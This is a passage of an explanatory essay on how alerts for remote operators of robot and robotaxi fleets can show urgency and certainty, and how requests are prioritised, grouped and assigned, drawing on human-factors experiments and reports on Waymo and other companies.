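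The participants had one robot to watch and knew that it might run into trouble. An operator who looked at each of 70 robots for ten seconds would need almost 12 minutes to check them all. Such checks might catch a robot on a wasteful route or one that has stood in a doorway for half an hour, but they would usually come too late to help someone trapped under a wheel.

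## Showing operators how urgent and how certain an alert is

When an alert arrives, an operator has to judge how much harm a delay would do and how likely the alert is to be true. These are the alert's urgency (L) and certainty (V) in the earlier formula for the expected harm of waiting, V × L. A display can show both, but most of the evidence on how to do this comes from students in simulators, and none of the experiments below included emergencies as rare as a robot fleet's.

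### Why one red warning can't show both

The table gives the expected harm of a 20-second delay for four hypothetical alerts. The unit is one interruption to the operator's current task, as before.

| | 1% chance that the alert is true | 90% chance that the alert is true |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent (a delay costs 500 if the alert is true) | A jolt that might be a collision: 5 | A jolt, and the camera shows a person on the ground: 450 |
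| Not urgent (a delay costs 1 if the alert is true) | A smudge that might be a dirty seat: 0.01 | A van that seems to block the lane: 0.9 |

If red means "probably true", the van gets a red warning and the unexplained jolt does not. An operator who follows the colors will deal with the van first, although the expected harm from a delay is more than five times as high for the jolt.

If red means "urgent", an unexplained jolt looks the same as a jolt with a person on the ground. Suppose the fleet reports 100 unexplained jolts a day, nearly all caused by potholes, and one with a person on the ground. Fewer than 2% of the red warnings then signal a real collision, and an operator who has learned this may open the alert for the near-certain collision expecting another pothole.

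The four alerts also need different responses. The unexplained jolt needs a quick look right away, while the person on the ground probably needs an ambulance. The van can wait until the operator finishes her current task, and the seat can wait until the end of the trip. A display could show urgency with color and certainty with words such as "possible impact" or "person on the ground".

### Alarms with several levels of certainty

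An ordinary alarm has one alert threshold, so weak evidence just above it produces the same signal as overwhelming evidence. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have more than one threshold. In the simplest version, evidence between two thresholds produces a warning and stronger evidence produces an alarm. If designers keep the lower threshold at the ordinary alarm's level, the system detects the same events, but the operator can see which alerts have strong evidence behind them. The researchers tested the idea on just four people and found a benefit only when participants were busy.

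Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey later ran larger tests in Berlin with a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and sent orders for chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. When the system raised an alert, they had to decide whether to repair the container.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared an ordinary alarm with likelihood alarms that had two or three alert levels. The 44 students could not check whether an alert was true, but they practiced with feedback and then learned what share of alerts was true at each level. In the test, 30 of 100 containers were faulty, and every system raised 68 alerts.

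| System | Level | Alerts | True alerts (approximate) | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Alarm | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Two levels | Warning | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Three levels | Low warning | 34 | 6 | 1 |
| | High warning | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Alarm | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with the ordinary alarm and the fewest with three levels. Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they failed to repair did not differ reliably between the systems.

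The number of missed faults may still have differed between the groups. Based on the table, students would have missed about 14 faults with the ordinary alarm, 12 or 13 with two levels and 10 with three if they chose at random within each level. With about 15 students per group, the experiment may have been too small to confirm a difference of that size.

Wiczorek and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey that produced a similar pattern. Participants acted on about 70% of alerts from an ordinary alarm. With a two-level system, they acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. The cry-wolf effect remained, but it mostly affected warnings, which people could ignore with less risk.

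Participants in that experiment also trusted the likelihood alarm more. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people may not see a false warning as an error, because a warning means only that a fault is possible. If so, a robot company could limit the damage from false alerts by telling operators when the evidence for an alert is weak.

### The cost of ignored low-level warnings

Students acted on only one of the 34 low warnings in the three-level system, about six of which were true. Ignoring the rest was sensible under the experiment's rules. Students lost two points for each unnecessary repair and each missed fault, so acting on every low warning would have caused about 28 errors to prevent about six.

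A missed emergency harms a robot company far more than a needless check does. If the hypothetical fleet kept its low threshold and added the high threshold from the earlier table, it would produce about 11 alarms a day, half of them true, and about 1,000 warnings, about four of them (0.4%) true. Waiting 20 seconds to open a warning would still do as much expected harm as two interruptions, so an operator should open each one at once. If she acted on one in 34, as the students did, she would respond to an emergency among the warnings only about once every eight days.

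Two levels could still be better than one. The earlier example assumed that operators respond promptly to 60% of alerts from the low threshold, and so to 5.7 real emergencies a day. If they responded promptly to 95% of the new alarms, they would reach the same total by responding promptly to only about 14% of the warnings. A company could measure both rates before deciding whether the extra level helps.

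More levels may also add less information than designers expect. The students with three levels acted on all the alarms and most of the high warnings but almost none of the low ones, much as if they had a single alarm with a stricter threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues proposed testing this explanation, and the experiment described earlier that compared a strict alarm with a sensitive one included such a test. Ten of the 14 students with three levels there ignored nearly all the low warnings, and students with the strict single alarm missed fewer faults than they did.

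But that result depends on how many faults the strict alarm detects. In the robot fleet, a single alarm at the high threshold would leave operators unaware of nearly half of the emergencies. Low-level warnings at least keep those cases on record, and the software could upgrade a warning if more evidence appeared, such as the robot failing to move again after a jolt.

### Letting operators see the evidence

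An operator who can check an alert may act on it, ignore it or look at the evidence before deciding. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a decision with up to two stages. If the alert seems almost certain to be true or false, the operator may skip the second stage, checking the evidence, so even good evidence won't help if she dismisses the alert without looking.

The earlier finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them comes from four experiments with 256 participants in total. The benefit remained when checking took more effort.

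Checking also takes time away from other tasks. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, half of the 60 participants could check an alert by opening a picture of the container's data, which showed 15 green marks if the container was fine and 16 if it was faulty. Participants with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of the alerts. Those with the two-level system checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and acted on the other alarms without checking. In total, this was about 63 checks with the ordinary alarm and 54 with the two-level system.

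Participants who could check the alarms made far fewer wrong decisions, and their decisions were equally good with either alarm system. However, they completed fewer chemical orders than participants who could not check. Participants with the likelihood alarm completed more orders than those with the ordinary one, whether or not they could check. When evidence is available, the main benefit of showing certainty may therefore be the time it saves for other work.

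A robot company can also save time by giving operators the evidence faster. Suppose each of the fleet's emergency alerts came with a short video that started just before the jolt, and an operator needed eight seconds instead of 30 to check it. The day's checks would take a little over two hours instead of eight and a half. The video would also show causes that had disappeared by the time she opened the live view, such as a dog that had run off.

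A video that is too short or poorly labeled could mislead the operator, as the Cruise crash illustrates. The display should show the software's interpretation separately from the images so that the operator can disagree with it.

Camera views are also less conclusive than the pictures in the experiment, which always showed whether an alarm was real. A child beside a wheel may be out of view, and an operator who sees an empty street could wrongly conclude that the alarm was false. The display could reduce this risk by marking areas that no working camera covers.

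### Priorities in process control rooms

Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long faced too many alarms. Two influential guides are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A signal that requires no response can go into a log or appear as an ordinary message.

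By this definition, a warning of a possible collision counts as an alarm even if it is probably false, because someone has to check it. A precautionary request that a robot will probably resolve alone would be harder to justify as an alarm. Applying the definition strictly would remove many trivial and self-clearing requests, but it would also remove the head start that Waymo and Cruise wanted from asking early.

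ISA-18.2 suggests an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, with about two as the most an operator can manage over long periods. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. EEMUA 191 contains similar figures. Both guides suggest giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Engineers assign priority based on how serious the consequences would be and how much time the operator has to prevent them, so priority shows how urgent an alarm is but not how certain it is.

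These figures rest more on industrial experience than on controlled experiments, and ISA-18.2 presents its targets as approximate. They also don't apply well to robots. At Cruise's 2023 request rate, each Waymo operator would get about 12 to 14 requests every ten minutes, which would count as a permanent flood. Fourteen simple confirmations at five seconds each would take just over a minute, while 14 possible collisions at 30 seconds each would take seven minutes. Limiting the share of time operators are busy would suit robot requests better than limiting the number of requests.

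The recommended priority shares could also mislead a robot company. Of the hypothetical fleet's 3,009 daily messages, 1,009 are emergency alerts, so about a third would have high priority. Raising the alert threshold to cut emergency alerts to 108 a day would lower the share to about 5%, but the software would miss 1.9 emergencies a day instead of 0.5. The company could also meet the 5% target by sending over 17,000 more trivial requests a day, but that would make the operators' work much worse.

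There is better evidence for prioritizing alarms in general than for these exact shares. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with mostly chemical engineering students as participants. One group of 22 had no alarm prioritization, while another of 23 had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms and prioritized the rest.

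In two scenarios with few alarms, the groups made errors about equally often. The third scenario was an alarm flood in which the reactor's cooling failed, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The group with prioritized alarms kept it safe for longer and made fewer errors, but Amazu and colleagues also reported that the group without prioritization adjusted the cooling more accurately.

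The comparison involved about 30 statistical tests, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The difference in error rates was modest enough to be one of these. The system also combined filtering with prioritization, so the experiment can't show which helped. It still suggests that a robot company should test its priority display during a simulated blackout, because a quiet shift might reveal no difference.

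### Sounds and spoken alerts

Sound lets an operator notice an alert while looking at something else. Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022) studied this in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*. Thirteen people each supervised five simulated farm robots while solving word-search puzzles, which kept their eyes busy. In each run of about eight minutes, the robots had 15 failures, such as a collision with a crop row or a blocked path, and participants had to tell the robots aloud how to recover.

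Each participant tried four kinds of alert. One used earcons, which are sounds with assigned meanings. A siren stood for the red robot, a taxi horn stood for the yellow one, and the number of coin sounds identified the type of failure. Another kind used short phrases, such as "Error at red." A third used full sentences, and the fourth was a silent display.

Participants preferred the short phrases. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated phrases 6.5 for ease of use, compared with 5.9 for sentences, 5.5 for earcons and 3.9 for the silent display. They also found phrases the least overwhelming. They often had to look up what the earcons meant during the first few failures. When the system spoke in sentences, they tended to answer before it had finished, and then had to repeat themselves when it did not register the answer.

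Their performance does not support the same conclusion, because the differences between alerts could easily be due to chance. Participants found 1.7 words a minute in the puzzle with phrases and between 1.4 and 1.6 with the other alerts. Kamboj and colleagues suggest that the small sample and errors in speech recognition may have hidden a real effect. The sounds identified the robot and the fault but not how urgent or certain the alert was. Every alert also reported a real failure, so the experiment can't show whether operators would still pay attention to a phrase after hundreds of false alarms.

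A very short phrase may also leave out something the operator needs. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested how much a spoken alert can omit. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers for four simulated drones and clicked on any value that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand described either most of the problems or only a few.

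One group's assistant announced problems in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. Once it ran out of speaking time, it only beeped. The other group's assistant used a model of what the participant already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the assistant could say just "battery low" and use the time saved to announce another problem.

Participants with the adaptive assistant caught 86% of problems, compared with 79% for the other group. The benefit was clear only when the briefing had covered few of the problems. The difference was especially large for problems that arose late in a scene. The adaptive assistant announced 83% of these, and its participants caught 90%. The other assistant ran out of time to announce any of them, and its participants caught 47%.

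Short alerts lasted about 1.7 seconds and full ones 2.8. Measured from the start of the alert, participants clicked on a correct value about half a second sooner with short alerts, even though they needed more time after the alert ended, presumably to work out what it meant. But ambiguity caused some misses. Participants caught 73% of problems when the alert could refer to any of three, compared with 97% when the same assistant named the problem in full.

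The assistants differed in wording, but the adaptive one also chose which problems to announce and when, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the benefit to shorter alerts alone. The adaptive assistant also had accurate information about what participants had read, because the researchers wrote the briefings. A robot company would have to guess what an operator knows, and a pooled operator may know nothing about a robot before it requests help.

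All the spoken alerts were true, and a problem arose about every five seconds, so participants always had reason to listen. The experiment did not test how people respond to a spoken alert about a rare emergency after many false ones. In that case, it is probably safer to name the robot and the suspected event in full. The extra second of speech would add little delay overall if emergency alerts were infrequent, while an operator who wrongly guessed which robot had hit someone could lose much more time.

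## Ordering, grouping and assigning requests

Even a clear alert has to wait while the operator is busy, and how long it waits depends partly on which request she opens next. In first-come order, she takes the oldest request. In shortest-job-first order, she takes the one she can answer fastest. In urgency order, or triage, she takes the one for which a delay would do the most harm. An open list shows her every waiting request and lets her choose.

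### Moving emergencies to the front

The operator in the earlier queueing example gets 108 requests an hour, takes an average of 30 seconds to answer each one and is busy 90% of the time. If the operator answers requests in the order they arrive, an emergency waits 270 seconds on average, as long as any other request.

Suppose the software moves emergencies to the front of the line but lets her finish the request she has already opened. If emergencies are rare, a new one will almost never find another ahead of it. There is a 10% chance that the operator is free and can start at once. Otherwise the emergency waits for the rest of her current answer, which takes another 30 seconds on average. (That is as long as a whole average answer because an emergency is more likely to arrive during a long answer than a short one.) The mean wait is therefore

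0.9 × 30 = 27 seconds.

Routine requests still wait about 270 seconds, because the few emergencies take up very little of her time.

She could start even sooner by abandoning her current request. With the harms assumed earlier, a 0.9% chance of a real emergency was enough to justify an interruption, so 27 seconds may still be too long to wait when a collision is possible.

The software also has to identify which requests are emergencies. If it labels 20% of them routine, those join the ordinary line, and the mean wait for an emergency rises to 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 270, or about 76 seconds. The correctly labeled emergencies still wait about 27 seconds on average, but the mislabeled ones wait more than four minutes.

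The opposite mistake is to label too many requests urgent. If a share u of requests is labeled urgent, and all requests take equally long to answer, urgent ones wait 27 / (1 − 0.9u) seconds on average and the others wait ten times as long. About a third of the hypothetical fleet's messages are emergency alerts, and nearly all of these are false.

| How the software labels requests | Mean wait for a real emergency | Mean wait for requests labeled routine |
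|---|---|---|
| No labels (first-come order) | 270 s | 270 s |
| Every emergency urgent, nothing else urgent | 27 s | 270 s |
| 20% of emergencies labeled routine | 76 s | 270 s |
| Every emergency urgent, along with enough false alarms to make up a third of all requests | 39 s | 386 s |

The software could label about 71% of all requests urgent before a correctly labeled emergency waited 76 seconds. Based on waiting time alone, a company should therefore label generously. But the formula assumes that the operator treats every request labeled urgent as urgent. At that rate, only about one in 225 requests labeled urgent would concern a real emergency in the hypothetical fleet, and the operator might soon stop taking the label seriously.

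A label may also become wrong while a request waits. For example, a robot stopped by a blocked lane has a routine problem, but the problem becomes urgent if an ambulance comes up behind it. The software should be able to upgrade a waiting request when new evidence arrives, such as a phone call from a fire crew.

Priority matters less in a large pool on an ordinary day, since a request to the 70 pooled operators in the earlier example waits only about a second anyway. But half an hour into the hypothetical blackout, a new request waited about 13 minutes. An emergency at the front of that line would wait less than half a second, because 70 busy operators finish 140 answers a minute, but an emergency labeled as routine would still wait 13 minutes.

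A company should therefore test how often automatic triage mislabels emergencies before relying on it. To be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 1%, the company would need it to label about 300 recorded emergencies without a mistake. The hypothetical fleet's software detects that many emergencies in about a month, but those records would leave out the ones it missed.

### Why the shortest job should not always come first

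Suppose an operator has to examine a possible collision, which takes 60 seconds, and answer four confirmations, which take five seconds each. If she handles the shortest requests first, the average wait is 10 seconds and the possible collision waits 20. If she examines the possible collision first, it doesn't wait, but the average rises to 54 seconds. A manager who tracks only the average wait would wrongly leave the possible collision until last.

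The difference grows in a busy queue because new short requests keep overtaking the long ones. Suppose three-quarters of the 108 hourly requests take exactly 10 seconds and the rest take exactly 90. Compared with first-come order, shortest job first cuts the mean wait from 315 seconds to 132. But the 90-second requests wait 406 seconds on average instead of 315, and one of them could easily be a possible collision. A company could avoid this by putting emergencies first and using shortest job first only for routine requests.

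### Letting operators choose

Any of these orders could fail to help if people work less well when software chooses for them. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments on this. As in the alarm-reliability experiment described earlier, participants marked victims they saw on simulated robots' cameras and drove failed robots to the next point on their routes.

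*Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) had already reported the first experiment. The researchers analyzed data from 30 people who each controlled six robots. Each person did three 15-minute sessions: one with an open list of all failures, one with a display that showed a single alarm at a time in order of arrival, and one without alarms. With the single-alarm display, participants had to deal with the current alarm before they could see the next. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered.

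In the second experiment, 30 people each managed eight robots and dealt with four kinds of failure, such as a frozen camera or a robot stuck against an obstacle. The researchers had timed ten other people to find out which failures took longest to fix. They compared an open list with two displays that showed one alarm at a time, either in order of arrival or with the quickest repair first.

| | Open list | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival | No alarms |
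|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: total time before participants selected failed robots | 933 s | – | 1,120 s | 1,210 s |
| First experiment: total time before participants selected robots with a victim in view | 1,303 s | – | 1,548 s | 1,559 s |
| Second experiment: failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 | – |
| Second experiment: victims on camera that participants missed | 15 | 13 | 11 | – |
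| Second experiment: wrong victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | – |

The open list led to the fastest response to failures and the most repairs. In the first experiment, though, its only statistically clear advantage for failures was over having no alarms. In the second, participants clearly resolved more failures with the open list than in order of arrival. Putting the quickest repair first had a borderline advantage over order of arrival.

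In the second experiment, participants found the open list more frustrating than either of the other displays, and with it they missed more of the victims who appeared on camera. They marked about the same total number of victims with every display. Robots drove slightly farther with the open list, so more victims may have come into view, although the difference in distance could be due to chance.

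Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing among robots took attention away from the camera images, which would explain the missed victims. They offer two main explanations for why operators did worse on repairs with the single-alarm displays. People may switch between tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the next task themselves, and a single alarm gives the operator little information about the other robots, so she has to work out the situation again at every switch.

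The evidence on awareness is mixed. In the second experiment, participants with the open list took about a third less time to mark a victim after selecting a robot than those who handled failures in order of arrival. In the first experiment, participants with the open list took the longest, at 17.6 seconds compared with 14.9 for those without alarms, though the paper's summary table shows the opposite.

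In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, the same researchers tested part of the explanation. They reasoned that operators would keep better track of the situation when switching between robots that were close together. But the average distance between successive robots was about the same whether participants chose from the open list or took failures in order of arrival. The researchers concluded that the difference remained unexplained.

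In both experiments, every alarm reported a real failure, and no failure was much more dangerous than the others. If most alarms were false, a display that shows one alert at a time would force the operator to deal with each false one before she could see a real emergency later in the queue. An open list would let her skip alerts that looked false, but some of those would be real.

Waymo's pool gives each operator one request at a time, like the single-alarm displays. Tesla's operators monitor the queue of help requests, according to Steakley's letter, but can't choose which car to help. A company could also keep emergencies at the top of the list and let operators choose among the routine requests.

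### Algorithms that assign operators to robots

People are not always good at deciding which robot to help. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people guided simulated robots through a building to collect up to 22 objects in eight minutes. A participant's score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, most participants sent in more robots than they could handle and lost some. They could have left two unused, but only three people did anything like that.

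Crandall and colleagues built a model to find a better order for helping robots. The model had four parts: how a robot's situation changes while the operator is helping it, how it changes while she is not, how long she takes to pick the next robot, and which one she picks. They estimated these parts from people's behavior. They could then change only the order in which robots were picked, simulate the mission and see whether the score improved.

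This works only if a new order leaves the other three parts unchanged. Experiments by Lewis and colleagues give some reason to doubt that, because people seemed to work less efficiently when software chose the robot. After a second study with people, Crandall and colleagues concluded that computing the best order and dictating it to operators was not enough. Small changes in the surroundings could make the model's predictions wrong, so they recommended using the predictions to guide operators, who could still apply their own judgment.

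Finding the best order also becomes harder as a fleet grows. If each of 70 robots can be in any of ten situations, the fleet has 10⁷⁰ possible combinations. *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets* (Dahiya, 2023) uses a shortcut called the Whittle index, which gives each robot a number based only on its own situation. Operators then go to the robots with the highest numbers. For the fleet of 70, the software would need only 700 index values.

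If a company had to pay for every minute of an operator's help, a robot's index would be the highest price per minute at which help for that robot was still worth buying.

Suppose each minute of delay carries a penalty of one unit, and an operator can free any stuck robot in one minute. A robot behind a double-parked van has a 70% chance each minute of getting free by itself, so without help it would wait about 1.4 minutes on average. Help saves about 0.4 minutes, so the robot's index is about 0.4. A robot wedged against a curb has only a 5% chance each minute and would wait 20 minutes on average, so its index is 19. The operator should help the wedged robot first, even if the other request came earlier. Requests likely to clear without help get a low index, and a high penalty for delay raises the index of a possible emergency.

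The shortcut is valid only for robots where raising the price of help never makes help worth buying in a situation where it wasn't before. Dahiya derived conditions for this that engineers can check separately for each robot. In simulations of robots that sometimes got stuck in a city, the method came close to the best possible assignment and beat other methods that could handle large fleets. Those results assume that the software has the right probabilities. If it misclassifies a person under a wheel as a van in the lane, the robot will get a low index, just as a mislabeled emergency joins the ordinary line.

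Robot companies can also move work between centers. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote in his letter to Markey that the company monitors its operators' workload in real time and, if necessary, transfers sessions to another center, brings in more operators or reduces the number of available robotaxis. Only reducing the number of robotaxis cuts the number of requests, since the other measures spread the same work over more people.

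### One answer for several robots

A single cause can trigger requests from many robots, and answering each one separately wastes time. After a shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars lined up at one intersection, with ambulances behind them. According to The Austin Chronicle, firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote operators. If each car had sent its own request to the pool, different operators might each have seen one stopped car without realizing that the line was blocking ambulances.

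Suppose five cars are blocked in a line and each sends a request for help. An operator needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and 10 seconds to advise each car. Handling the five requests separately takes 150 seconds of work in total. One operator who handles them as a group needs only 70 seconds and can clear the front car first. The group can also have a higher priority than any single request, because five blocked cars may do more harm than one.

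Grouping similar requests may help even when they have different causes. Lewis and colleagues suggest that showing the quickest repairs first brought similar failures together, which let participants repeat a procedure instead of switching to a new one.

When requests are grouped, one mistake can affect the whole group. If operators answer 2% of requests incorrectly and 50 robots send separate requests, one robot gets a wrong answer on average. If an operator gives all 50 a single answer, the average is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 get the wrong answer at once. Fifty robots blocking the same district is probably much worse than 50 isolated mistakes on different days.

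A second operator could check the answer before it goes to the whole group. If the two make independent errors, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%, but both may misread the same unclear image. The check requires one extra answer instead of 50. Software could also send the answer to one robot first and wait to see whether it works, unless the delay would be dangerous.

A group should include only requests with the same question for the operator. An alert about a person or an impact should stay separate, for the same reason that information about a blackout should not silence it. The display should also show how many robots are in the group and let the operator open each robot's request, because a robot that looks slightly different from the rest may have a different problem.

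### Specialists for emergencies

Waymo sends its most complex cases to its specialist Event Response Team. According to McNamara's letter, the team's members are the company's most senior and experienced operators. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and police, arrange towing and collect data for reports to regulators. The whole team is in the United States, where about half of Waymo's operators work, so probably no more than 35 of the roughly 70 operators on duty at any time are specialists, and perhaps far fewer.

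Specialists get more practice with real incidents, but if they received all of the hypothetical fleet's emergency alerts, they would also receive all of its false alarms. General operators could screen the alerts first. In the earlier calculation, an operator who judged as well as the software would pass on about 19 cases a day, nearly half of them real. The specialists could then take each case seriously, but alarm fatigue would remain a problem for the general operators.

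Screening can also make an emergency wait twice, once for each group. Routing alerts by the display levels described earlier could shorten the wait. An alert with strong evidence, such as a jolt and a person on the ground, could go straight to a specialist, while an unexplained jolt could go to the first free operator.

A small team also needs a lot of spare time to respond quickly. Suppose a larger fleet has five specialists, and each incident takes one of them ten minutes on average. With 15 incidents an hour, the specialists are busy only half the time, but about 13% of incidents occur when all five are busy, and those wait four minutes on average. With 24 incidents an hour, 55% have to wait, for an average of ten minutes. A company with a specialist team should have a backup for when everyone is busy, such as general operators who can at least call an ambulance.

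Some of the team's duties may be better left to other people. In Dahiya's study of interruptions, 39 participants monitored simulated robots and sometimes had to do a second task. Their performance depended mainly on the number of robots, and interruptions had little effect. But interruptions unrelated to the robots, such as messages, made the work feel much more demanding. Collecting data for regulators could similarly burden someone who might have to respond to a collision at any moment.

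### Sleeping riders and calls to 911

An operator who can't tell whether there is an emergency may pass the problem to the public emergency services. A remote Waymo assistant tried repeatedly to wake Ditto Kasendar, the rider mentioned earlier, through the car's speakers. The assistant then called 911, and firefighters woke him, according to *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026), a July Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

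The caller in that case was a person. According to the report, company protocols often require remote assistants to call 911 when a rider doesn't respond. OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary, attributes the calls to AI systems, which contradicts the newspaper's account. Software may still start the process. When a passenger gave birth in a Waymo car in San Francisco in December 2025, the car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant checked on her and contacted 911.

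Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander with the area's emergency medical service, said only about 3% of such calls required taking the passenger to a hospital. The Los Angeles Times does not identify who made each call, so some may have come from passersby rather than remote assistants.

Most of these calls were false alarms in the sense that the rider had failed to respond but was not in medical danger. The share of real emergencies may be somewhat higher than 3%, because paramedics can treat some people without taking them to a hospital. Even 3% is higher than the share of true alerts in the hypothetical fleet.

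A single call is probably justified when the operator has no other way to find out whether the rider is ill. By the earlier rule, she should call if V × L is greater than C. With V at 3%, calling is worthwhile if missing a real emergency would be more than about 33 times as bad as sending out a crew for nothing. That seems likely if the rider may have stopped breathing.

But C is different for the company and the city. The company loses a few minutes of an operator's time, while the city has to send paramedics or firefighters whom someone else may need. So the company could benefit from calling even when the chance of an emergency was far below 3%. Smith, the legal scholar, told Bloomberg that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. Charging companies for needless calls would give them a reason to make fewer, but operators might then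 hesitate when a rider was ill.

Better evidence of the rider's condition would help without discouraging calls. According to Patterson, Austin dispatchers treat a rider as a possible heart attack case if the remote assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing. A clearer view of the rider's chest could let the assistant report breathing, and dispatchers could adjust their response. The company could also send its own staff to wake someone who was clearly asleep. Robotaxi companies already pay nearby gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

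The alert in Kasendar's case was false, but the response would have been too slow in a real emergency. Firefighters arrived nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended, so if his heart had stopped, he would almost certainly have died. The newspaper doesn't give the time of the first attempt to wake him or of the 911 call, so the cause of the delay is unclear.

There is no evidence that these calls have made Austin's crews slower to respond. Ninety-nine calls in nine months is about one every three days across the city, probably too few to desensitize individual paramedics. But responders already call these incidents "sleepers", and Patterson told the city council that he didn't want to commit significant resources to calls that usually turn out to be harmless. A smaller response would be reasonable for most riders, but it could delay help for the few who need a hospital. If rides in Austin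 grew fivefold and nothing else changed, crews would get almost two such calls a day.
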